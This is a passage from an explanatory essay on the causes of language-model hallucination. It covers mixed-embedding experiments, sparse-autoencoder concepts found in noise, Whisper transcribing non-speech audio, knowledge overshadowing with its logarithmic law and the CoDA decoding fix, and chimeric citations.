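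The models treated a mixture of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and whether it meowed, in their answers, depended on where it lay between the two. There are no results for Llama 2 and Phi 3 on this test because their tokenizers split the two sentences into different numbers of tokens, so the sentences couldn't be mixed position by position.

The researchers also mixed logical operators, such as AND ("true AND false" is false) and OR ("true OR false" is true). Mixtures of these two behaved like "fuzzy" operators, with truth values in between. The researchers report results for AND–OR mixtures in all six models, but for mixtures of AND with XOR or NAND only in Llama 3 and the two Gemmas. These results are hard to interpret because the models often got even the unmixed operators wrong.

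In another experiment, the researchers gave words a fractional length by multiplying a word's weight in attention by a "duration" that is normally 1. They showed Llama 3 the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned. As they shortened the words, the answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Across 200 such counting tasks, the models gave an average of 2.9 different answers per sentence as the duration varied, although the number of words never changed.

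The yes-or-no results are weaker evidence of meaning than they look. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so the probabilities had to pass through intermediate values. Diffusion models blur sharp jumps for the same reason. If a model answers "yes" to the fruit question for both apples and bananas, "yes" is also the least surprising answer for inputs between them.

The changes weren't very gradual, either. The researchers asked four questions about each of 50 pairs of objects and measured the steepest part of each change relative to its total size. A steady change from one object to the other would score 1. The average score was 6.2, so much of the change typically happened over a short stretch.

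In 21% of the usable cases (10% for Gemma 2 and 32% for Llama 3), the probability of "yes" or "no" fell at least 5 percentage points outside the range set by the two real words. These cases need explaining because a weighted average of the two answers would always stay within that range.

### Why the answer can be green

Apples can be green and so can unripe bananas, which suggests an ordinary explanation for the colour. Take some invented figures. A model expects apples to be red with 70% probability, green with 28% and yellow with 2%, and bananas to be yellow with 70%, green with 28% and red with 2%. Averaging gives 36% red, 36% yellow and 28% green, so green comes last. (If green were a closer second for both fruits, it could win even by averaging.)

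Now multiply the two probabilities for each colour and take the square root:

red: √(0.70 × 0.02) ≈ 0.12; yellow: √(0.02 × 0.70) ≈ 0.12; green: √(0.28 × 0.28) = 0.28.

Rescaled to add up to 100%, the probabilities are 54% for green and 23% each for red and yellow. Green is the most likely because it is the only colour that is reasonably likely for both fruits. Its probability is also well above the 28% it has for either fruit alone, so a multiplicative mixture can give a colour a probability outside the range between its probabilities for the two real words.

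Some evidence that mixed embeddings work this way comes from *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026), a study of language models that fill in several missing words at once. If the answer is either Harry Potter or Star Wars, such a model may choose the two words separately and write "Harry Wars". One remedy is to give each undecided position a mixture of the embeddings of its most likely words and run the model again. In all four models tested, the next predictions were closer to a multiplicative mixture than to an average. For LLaDA, one of the four, the predictions had a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.04 from the multiplicative mixture and 0.21 from the average.

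This supports the explanation of green only indirectly. The models Kawamura and colleagues studied generate text differently from Llama or Gemma, and their mixtures also included the embedding that marks a blank.

Blending two sentences can also produce a sensible new one. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses SONAR, a model that turns a sentence into one embedding and back into text. SONAR produced "I like to walk in the park" from the point halfway between the embeddings of "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library". At a quarter and three quarters of the way between them, it returned one of the original sentences unchanged.

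### Mixed embeddings in use

Users can't type a mixture of words, but models do receive mixed embeddings in Soft Thinking, an experimental method for reasoning models. Instead of choosing one word at each step, a program feeds the model the average of the likely words' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Its developers hoped this would let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once.

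*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's prediction after a mixture of words was usually almost identical to its prediction after the most probable word alone. Basic Soft Thinking, which feeds such mixtures back into the model, scored 2 to 6 percentage points lower than ordinary word-by-word sampling in three 32-billion-parameter models, averaged over eight benchmarks. When two words that led to different continuations were mixed 60:40, traces of both appeared in the first two or three layers, and then the more heavily weighted word's continuation took over.

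Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) reached a similar conclusion on weaker evidence in *The Illusion of Superposition?*. They replaced single mixtures with their most probable word and found that the model's internal activity barely changed. But those mixtures were lopsided. In the larger of their two models, the average entropy of the weights was 0.18, about the same as for a 96:4 mixture of two words, so dropping the less probable words removed little.

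The 60:40 experiment is the better comparison for apples and bananas. It suggests that one ingredient dominates when the two lead to different continuations, which fits the steep changes from "yes" to "no". Words as similar as "apples" and "bananas" have most of their associations in common, so more answers can suit both. According to *CoTS* (2026), repeatedly feeding mixtures back into a model can also make its internal state drift, and the text may become unstable or repetitive.

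### Splitting activity into concepts

Noise is a more realistic test than a mixed word, because any grid of pixels is a valid picture. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) gave noise to the image half of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. They examined its internal activity with sparse autoencoders because CLIP doesn't generate text.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to describe a model's activity as a sum of a few recognizable parts. Many researchers assume that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activity, and that it has many more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. If x is the activity at one layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

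x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i,

where d_i is the direction for concept i, f_i ≥ 0 is how strongly that concept is active, and b is a constant. For a photo of a dog on a beach, one would hope for large values of f for "dog" and "sand" and zeros nearly everywhere else. Training minimizes

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ Σ_i f_i.

The second term penalizes activity, which pushes most of the f_i to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The autoencoder learns the concepts without labels, and researchers name each one afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most. CLIP's activity at each layer consists of 768 numbers for each patch of the image, and the autoencoders had 49,152 concepts available to describe them.

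### Concepts from pure noise

Suresh and colleagues showed CLIP 1.3 million pictures of random pixels and trained one autoencoder for each of its 12 layers, using only the activity these pictures produced. They then showed CLIP 50,000 ImageNet photos and, for a random selection of the autoencoders' concepts, found the 16 photos that activated each concept most strongly.

In the early layers, the concepts matched textures such as those of dishrags. In later layers, they matched bookshelves, sharks, elephants and carved pumpkins. To measure how consistent each concept was, the researchers used CLIP's text embeddings to compare the labels of its 16 photos. Many concepts had an average label similarity above 0.75, where 1 means identical, and the researchers called these concepts pure.

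The steering test was stricter. The researchers took 32 photos that didn't activate a concept, added a large amount of its direction d_i to CLIP's activity, and checked which label CLIP then matched to each photo. A concept passed only if all 32 photos switched to its label. Fewer concepts passed this test, and they were mainly in the early and middle layers.

These tests show that the directions are meaningful within CLIP. It's less certain that CLIP represents noise as containing elephants, because the label "elephant" comes from the photos. A direction that is active for both noise and elephants might represent something they share, such as a wrinkled texture.

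### More concepts in shuffled inputs

For the next experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained new autoencoders on ordinary photos and text. They then cut photos into squares and texts into runs of words, shuffled the pieces, and counted the concepts that were active at all. The text model was Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The effect was largest in these two layers:

| Photos | Active concepts in CLIP, layer 6 | Text | Active concepts in Pythia, layer 9 |
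|---|---|---|---|
| Unshuffled | 966 | Unshuffled | 68 |
| Squares of 112 pixels | 974 | Runs of 30 words | 71 |
| Squares of 56 pixels | 987 | Runs of 6 words | 91 |
| Squares of 28 pixels | 1,004 | Single words | 149 |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that transformers impose more structure as the input becomes less structured, which they call "conceptual wandering". The text result is substantial, since the number of concepts more than doubled and rose strongly in every layer from 7 to 11. The image result is much weaker. The largest rise was 4%, and no other layer gained more than about 8 concepts.

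The image autoencoder also wasn't very sparse. At layer 6 it used 966 concepts to describe 768 numbers, although 768 suitable directions can describe any such list exactly. Some of the extra concepts may also be responses to real edges created by the shuffling. This version of CLIP processes an image in patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so shuffling squares 28 pixels wide puts new edges inside those patches.

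A rise in active concepts is compatible with the finding by Kang, Setlur and colleagues that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals and more constant outputs. The count of active concepts includes every concept with activity above zero, however faint, so many concepts can be weakly active while the output still drifts towards a default.

### Does the autoencoder create the concepts?

An autoencoder trained on ordinary text learns to describe the language model's activity on such text with few concepts. Shuffled text produces activity that the autoencoder hasn't learned to describe, and it may need more concepts for that reason alone. In that case, part of the rise from 68 to 149 comes from a gap in the autoencoder's training data and is weak evidence about the language model.

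Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much autoencoders find when there is little to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on Pythia models after replacing the models' parameters with random numbers. A language model described each concept the autoencoders found, then used the description to predict which words would activate it. In many settings, the concepts from the random models scored about as well as those from trained ones.

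But the random models' concepts were simpler and often responded to only one or a few tokens. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found little similarity between concepts from a randomized Pythia model and those from the original. An elephant concept that covers different poses and backgrounds is therefore unlikely to come from the autoencoder alone, and probably reflects something CLIP learned about elephants.

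Heap and colleagues also fed a trained model random numbers in place of each word's embedding, and the descriptions then did no better than chance. This doesn't refute the CLIP result, because the words in Heap's test had no connection with what the model received, whereas Suresh and colleagues tested their noise concepts on real photos.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on real language models but kept the concepts' directions close to random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of editing the model's facts through the concepts, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal ones. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will line up with a recognizable theme by chance. The researchers also built artificial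 data from 3,200 known concepts, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, although all four reproduced the data fairly well.

The purity and steering tests resemble the ones that nearly random directions passed. Suresh and colleagues didn't compare their noise concepts with random directions, so we can't tell how many random directions would also have passed.

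The researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. Two autoencoders trained on noise shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers. The researchers take the dip as further evidence of wandering. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on ordinary text also find different concepts depending on their starting point, and that the unshared concepts are often interpretable. A low overlap may therefore be due to the method as much as the noise.

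### From active concepts to unfaithful summaries

Suresh and colleagues then tested whether concepts could predict hallucinations. Gemma 2B-IT, a small language model, summarized 1,006 articles. A separate model, HHEM-2.1, scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). The researchers recorded how strongly each concept was active while Gemma read each article, and fitted a linear model to predict the score from these values. They tested the linear model on articles they hadn't used to fit it.

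The best predictions came from layer 11, with an R² of 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52 between predicted and actual scores. Using the concepts reduced the typical error by only about 15% compared with guessing the average score every time (√(1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.85). The model also correctly classified scores as above or below the median 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions from layer 18 were no better than chance.

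An R² of 0.27 is still respectable for a prediction based only on the article. But it doesn't show that wandering causes hallucinations. The articles were ordinary text, and the linear model used which concepts were active, not how many, so it may have learned that some subjects or styles are harder to summarize.

To test for a cause, the researchers switched off the ten concepts, out of 16,384, that mattered most to the prediction. Among the quarter of articles with the worst summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. But scores that start so close to the maximum have little room to rise, so almost any change to the summaries would tend to lower the average. The paper doesn't report a comparison test with ten other concepts switched off, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to these ten. The score also reflects more than invention. In one of the examples that improved,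 the original summary was a vague moral about staying positive that left out the boy's illness.

Results on other tests were mixed. The measure is AUC, the chance that a hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a correct one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The concept method scored 0.71 on TriviaQA, slightly better than the best other method, which scored 0.69. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, it scored only 0.54, while a method that compares several generated answers scored 0.66.

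*HalluSAE* (2026) also uses autoencoder concepts to detect hallucinations and reports higher figures, with an AUC of 0.93 on data like its training set and 0.80 on TriviaQA. The drop suggests that some of what such a detector learns is specific to its training data.

### Noise that users really send

Real inputs can be close to noise, particularly in audio. A phone left recording picks up traffic, wind and humming machines. Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model from OpenAI, sometimes transcribes such sounds as fluent sentences.

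*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper on about 27,000 clips of mostly non-speech sounds. The small version treated 73% of them as speech, and the large version 87%. One collection included some clips with voices, but removing them hardly changed the rate for that collection. The researchers counted a clip as a hallucination if it passed Whisper's built-in filter for non-speech, so the figures measure how often the filter failed, not how often Whisper invented text.

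Whisper's training data may explain the habit. It learned from 680,000 hours of internet audio, and Aparin and colleagues point out that some of the silence, noise and music there probably came with unrelated text. If so, the problem is bad examples of noise rather than a lack of them, and Whisper may have learned to write something when nobody is speaking.

As in Gemma, activity inside Whisper helped predict its errors. A simple classifier using autoencoder concepts had an average AUC of 0.74 for small Whisper and 0.80 for large Whisper. With raw activity instead, the averages were 0.76 and 0.77, so the autoencoder added little to prediction.

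The autoencoder was more useful for changing what Whisper did. Adjusting ten concepts in each of two layers of the large version cut the share of non-speech clips treated as speech from 87% to 27%, while adjusting the raw activity in one layer only cut it to 82%. The error rate on clear English speech rose from 2.1% to 3.7%. On one set of Chinese recordings, the share of wrong characters rose from 9% to 60%, probably in part because the autoencoder had learned from audio without Chinese speech.

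## How common facts displace rare ones and produce blended statements

Whisper writes sentences for sounds that contain no speech, but language models also make things up when the question is clear and their training data covers the subject. When researchers asked one for a famous singer in North Korea, it named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this answer to illustrate overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares part of its wording. The model presumably named Kim because "North Korea" influenced its answer more than "singer" did.

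The training data may well mention North Korean singers, but the gap lies in how rarely it mentions them compared with Kim in similar sentences. Researchers can check such frequencies for Olmo-7B because its training text is public. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked Olmo who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, and it answered Albert Einstein. They counted 11,365 mentions of the affirmative kind in the training text and 7,265 of the negated kind, so the negated kind was rarer but far from absent.

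In another example from the 2024 paper, Olmo was asked for outstanding female AI scientists and included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The gap here is plainer, with 431 mentions for men and none for women. The paper lists only five such prompts, which illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

### Paired facts and a logarithmic law

To measure overshadowing, the researchers trained models on pairs of facts with shared wording. "Happy New" continues with "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" continues with "Day". If "Happy New Year" is much more common in the training data, a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The relative hallucination rate is

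R = P(common answer | rare prompt) / P(common answer | common prompt).

Suppose a model completes "Happy New" with "Year" 95% of the time and "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 38% of the time. Then R is 0.38/0.95, or 40%. R is measured relative to the first rate because a model that hasn't learned the common answer can't misapply it.

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues made up facts from random tokens, which let them control exactly how often each one appeared. They varied three things. Popularity, P, is the number of training examples of the common fact for each example of the rare one, and it ranged from 2:1 to 100:1. Length, L, is the length of the whole rare prompt divided by the length of the part that sets it apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", they count seven words, of which only "singer" is distinctive, so L is 7. The third was model size, S, from 160 million to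 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They found that

R = α log(P/P_c), R = β log(L/L_c) and R = γ log(S/S_c),

each with the other two quantities held fixed. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the results. Under a logarithmic law every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 5:1 to 10:1 raises R as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1.

The 2024 paper gives exact rates for a similar experiment with random tokens:

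| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Pythia 1B | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

These rates are very high given that the rare facts were in the training data. The law also can't hold at every ratio. In the table, Llama 2's rate rises 21.5 percentage points between 10:1 and 100:1, so under the law it would be about 121% at 1,000:1.

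The law predicts fairly well within its range. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the random-token results and used it to predict R for models fine-tuned on English sentences with invented dates, places and other facts. The predictions had an average relative error of 8%, or four percentage points for a true rate of 50%.

The 2025 paper is less clear about how the models were trained. It describes the random-token experiments as training from scratch, but its appendix lists the same models under fine-tuning and mentions fine-tuning Llama 2 on the random-token data, so some of the models probably started from their released versions. This matters little for the effect of popularity, since no released model could have already learned these facts, but it complicates comparisons between models of different sizes.

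The paper also gives a theoretical explanation, based on a bound on a model's error on new examples of the common fact. The bound gets tighter as the number of common examples grows and the shared wording gets longer, and R rises under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overshadowing is a side effect of generalizing well from the common fact. This is plausible, but the bound doesn't cover the rare fact, so it can't prove that the model must get the rare fact wrong.

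The effect of length also appears in a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a version of the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment in which the cat is already dead when it goes into the box. When they asked briefly how likely the cat was to be alive when the box was opened, GPT-4o correctly replied 0%. When they described the whole apparatus at length and mentioned only once that the cat was dead, it replied 50%, the answer to the well-known version, in which the cat starts out alive.

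### Do larger models overshadow more?

Under the law, R rises with model size, which is surprising because larger models generally know more. The evidence for this rise is uneven. In the Pythia family, whose models differ mainly in size, the average rate across the four ratios is 77.3% for the smallest model and 82.1% for the largest, but the three in between all average 78% to 79%. At 100:1, the smallest model has a higher rate than the largest. Llama 2 7B averages 90.3%, but it differs from Pythia in design and original training as well as size.

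Tests of factual recall point the other way. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and had an automated service check the 8,913 references they produced. Each reference got a score for being real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.48 log₁₀ N + 0.46 log₁₀ T − 5.19.

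N is the number of parameters, which has to be in billions for the constants to make sense, and T is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the training data mentions it. The formula gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model size | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.81 |

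The larger model does much better on both topics, and it does about as well on the rare one as a model of 47 billion parameters would on the common one. The formula explains only 60% of the variation, so individual results can differ widely from its predictions. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. Half of the papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had at least 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

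These findings don't strictly contradict the law, because the studies measured different things. Smith and colleagues let each model choose its references, so it could stick to papers it had learned well, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked about a specific rare fact. Zhang's English data also gave the models very few examples to learn from. At a ratio of 2:1, for example, there were two of the common fact and one of the rare fact. Under those conditions, a larger model may pick up the common pattern faster and still retain more of the rare facts after ordinary training. So the law gives no good reason to expect more factual errors from a larger model in normal use.

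Large models still do worse on rare topics, though. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works.

### Subtracting the common answer

If a model gives too little weight to one word in the prompt, a program can look for that word and amplify its effect. Zhang and colleagues call their method for this CoDA. It hides one token of the prompt at a time and checks how the model's predictions change. If they hardly change, the hidden token may be overshadowed. The program then scores each possible next token y by

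log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the token hidden),

which favours answers that the hidden token makes more likely.

Qwen, a Chinese model, answered "Yoshua Bengio" when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. Bengio is Canadian. Suppose a model gives him a probability of 40% with the full prompt and 50% with "African" hidden, while an African researcher gets 10% and 1%. The program scores each name by the log of the ratio between its two probabilities. Bengio gets ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 and the other researcher gets ln(0.1/0.01) = 2.30, so the program picks the African researcher. This score alone could also promote nonsense, such as a token that rises from 0.0001% to 0.01%, so the program considers only tokens at least 1% as probable as the top one.

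The researchers tested CoDA on two small models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | With CoDA | Mistral 7B | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs that must end in an unusual word | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Passages with the usual answer swapped for another | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Invented events and dates | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Random-token facts | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

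These are large gains for a method that needs no extra training, but most answers are still wrong in three of the four tests. CoDA also worked less well as the common fact became more dominant, which is when it would be most useful. On general tests, it had a small and mixed effect on Llama 2, whose score fell from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU, for example, but rose from 22.1% to 24.3% on a set of questions from Google searches. Asking the models to reason step by step helped less than CoDA on most tests and slightly reduced accuracy on the invented dates.

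### How associations add up

Overshadowing describes a contest between two facts. Sun and colleagues give a more general account, in which every part of a prompt makes some answers more likely and others less. The parts are subsequences, meaning tokens in their original order but not necessarily next to each other. The association between a subsequence s and an answer o is

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o | s is in the prompt) / P(o) ].

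The score is zero if s makes no difference, positive if it makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. If the subsequences occur independently of each other, the scores add up:

log P(o | prompt) = log P(o) + Σ Ψ(o, s),

where the sum runs over all the subsequences in the prompt. Most have practically no association with the answer, so a few usually decide the result.

In one example, Olmo completes a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would be correct, but Olmo tends to name singers born elsewhere. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, since he composed songs for the film. The word *never* doesn't seem to make a difference.

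The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Assume that each name has a probability of 0.1% before the model reads the prompt. The numbers in brackets are the factors by which each part multiplies that probability, and Ψ is the natural logarithm of the factor:

| Part of the prompt | Ψ for Elton John | Ψ for Elvis Crespo |
|---|---|---|
| "singer" and "El" | 3.7 (×40) | 2.3 (×10) |
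| "born in New York" | −0.7 (×0.5) | 1.8 (×6) |
| "Lion King" | 1.6 (×5) | 0 (×1) |
| Total | 4.6 (×100) | 4.1 (×60) |

The model gives Elton John 10% and Elvis Crespo, the right answer, 6%. Without the film, Elton John would get 2% and Crespo would rank first. The model has used the birthplace, but other words outweigh it.

The independence assumption is strong. "Lion" and "King" often occur together in text about the film, so counting ×5 for each would multiply Elton John's probability by 25 for what is really one piece of evidence. That would bring it to 50%, and a third word from the film, such as "Simba", would bring it to an impossible 250%. Sun and colleagues argue that a transformer can store different subsequences in nearly perpendicular directions, which lets it add their effects without mixing them up. But storing them this way doesn't make the words independent in real text. They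 offer the formula as an intuition for why hallucinations occur, and it is more useful for that than for calculating probabilities.

Their experiments don't depend on exact addition. A search program replaced parts of a prompt at random and looked for the tokens most strongly associated with a wrong answer. The researchers then kept those tokens, up to half of the prompt, and filled in the rest with other text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for tokens chosen by the best standard method that finished in time.

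In one case, the researchers asked GPT-4o to summarize a paper from its web address alone. GPT-4o instead described a much better-known paper, which introduced a training method called Adam. Fragments of the address were enough to make GPT-4o mention Adam again, even when the rest of the prompt was gibberish or a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

For Olmo, the researchers could also compare these triggers with the training text. They calculated what share of the documents containing a trigger also contained the wrong answer. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error, which is good evidence that the associations come from the data.

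Sun and colleagues also analysed a simplified transformer to explain why training leaves rare associations weak. The force with which training corrects an association is at most proportional to

(how often the subsequence occurs) × |predicted probability − true probability|.

If one subsequence occurs in one training example out of a thousand and another in one out of a million, the rarer one gets about a thousandth as much correction for the same error. A model can therefore have a low average loss and still get many rare associations wrong.

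Associations with wording also help explain how fine-tuning can damage existing knowledge. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), training a model on facts it doesn't know reduces its attention to the key names in a question. The resulting errors spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with related meanings.

### Facts that a model has but doesn't use

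A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacked the right fact or failed to use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* separates these cases with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone who could be either of the two, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a description fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten until it adds that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The researchers separately asked whether each scientist had won the prize.

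Without web access, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist in 10% to 12% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6% to 24%, depending on how much reasoning they did. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning was wrong in 37%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong in only about 3%, but Gemini had helped write the questions. In its low-reasoning setting, Claude got both separate facts right for 76% of the questions and still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

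Models made fewer errors in every setting when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For Claude with little reasoning, the error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. This doesn't fit the simplest version of overshadowing, in which models favor the more famous name. Errors may be lower in these cases because the decisive fact concerns the wrong scientist, and models recall such facts better about famous people. A name's popularity is therefore a poor predictor of these errors, which may depend instead on how strongly the name is associated with a particular prize, job or university. The researchers couldn't test this directly because the models' training data is secret.

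### When one detail changes the usual answer

Language models make the same kind of mistake in everyday reasoning. Someone returning a rental car to an agency across the street should drive, because the car has to get there. But walking makes sense for most errands across the street, and models often recommend it here too.

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, collected 100 such questions in March 2026, five in each of 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away when the boat needs repairing. Another asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider when the internet is down. In each case, one condition defeats an answer that would normally be right. The results were:

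| Model | Correct answers | Questions right in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24% |

The category with the rental car and the boat was one of the two hardest, with 40% correct on average. GPT-4o got none of these right. Choosing at random between walking and driving would be right half the time, so GPT-4o consistently favored the usual answer rather than guessing. Tang attributes this to patterns that are correct in most similar situations, which matches overshadowing, although nobody has counted those patterns in the training data.

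Scores for single categories are imprecise. The paper mentions ten runs per question, but its tables count 300 answers per model, which is three per question and 15 per category. One answer therefore changes a category's score by 6.7 percentage points. Extended thinking raised overall scores by about 3 points, but there is too little data to tell which categories it helped or hurt. Tang also had no human test group to confirm that people find the questions easy.

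*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports similar results from a larger test of 500 everyday questions with two options, such as whether to submit an original receipt or a copy to payroll when another office needs the original for a refund. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 36.4%. The paper also offers a theorem in which the more frequent pattern determines the answer, but the theorem assumes much of what needs explaining, because it takes for granted that the details of the prompt don't shift the balance between the two patterns.

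None of these models is among the newest, and BrainBench has no published scores for their successors. The closest evidence comes from SimpleBench, another test with trick questions about everyday situations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that nine people averaged 83.7% on it. A guide on the website Tabbit says the more recent Claude Fable 5.1 exceeds the human baseline. The guide is weak evidence for a specific score, but its claim fits the large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Newer models may have improved partly because they trained on discussions of a viral question about driving to a car wash.

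### References assembled from real parts

A scholarly reference lists authors, a title, a year and a journal or conference, and a model can take each part from a different real work. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) calls the result a chimeric reference. Its parts are plausible and some come from real publications, but together they describe a publication that doesn't exist.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a blended reference in the computing education literature. The title and conference belonged to a real paper, but the listed authors were all wrong. They were prominent researchers in the field who hadn't written any paper together that year. A manual check of 464 suspicious references confirmed that 30, spread over 14 papers, contained made-up information. At one major conference, the number of these references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

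Research on language technology has the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all the papers from three leading conference series, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that doesn't exist, and half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025.

Such references are a small share of citations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* checked 9,012 references in 50 survey papers about AI and found nine chimeric ones and four that were probably invented, or about one in 700 altogether. Automated checks can easily miss them. Eight of the 13 first passed as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Checks can also mistake real works for fake ones, since 41 real works had a faulty identifier, such as a wrong catalogue number.

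Published papers contain only the errors that their authors failed to catch, and some of those may be human mistakes. Smith and colleagues' test shows what models produce before anyone corrects it:

| Llama model | Fully verified | In between | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 15% | 13% |

The middle group includes real papers with a wrong author, year or journal, and cases the checking service couldn't resolve. One of the researchers co-founded that service, but the others had its ratings checked by hand. Its ratings matched the human ones 94% of the time, and it never rated a fabricated reference as real.

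Very small models reuse templates instead. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

Larger models can credit a less famous paper to a famous author, which is overshadowing in its original sense. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper whose title begins "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The correct answer is Yi Tay, but DeepSeek named Kaplan, the lead author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws.

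## Rare facts and invented names: answers where nothing is known

In overshadowing, the training data contains the right fact but a more common one displaces it. Language models also get questions whose answers appear nowhere in their training data. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

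A birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning you can't work it out from other facts such as the person's job, home town or taste in music. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones such as 572 < 120,523. A model that has never read that comparison can still get it right by learning how numbers work. Reading a million other people's birthdays only teaches it what a date looks like, so if it guesses a birthday it hasn't seen, it will give a correctly formed date that is right about once in 365 times.

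### Estimating what the data leaves out

Statisticians can estimate how often the facts missing from a text collection would come up, even though nobody can list them. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. It counts singletons, the facts that appear exactly once.

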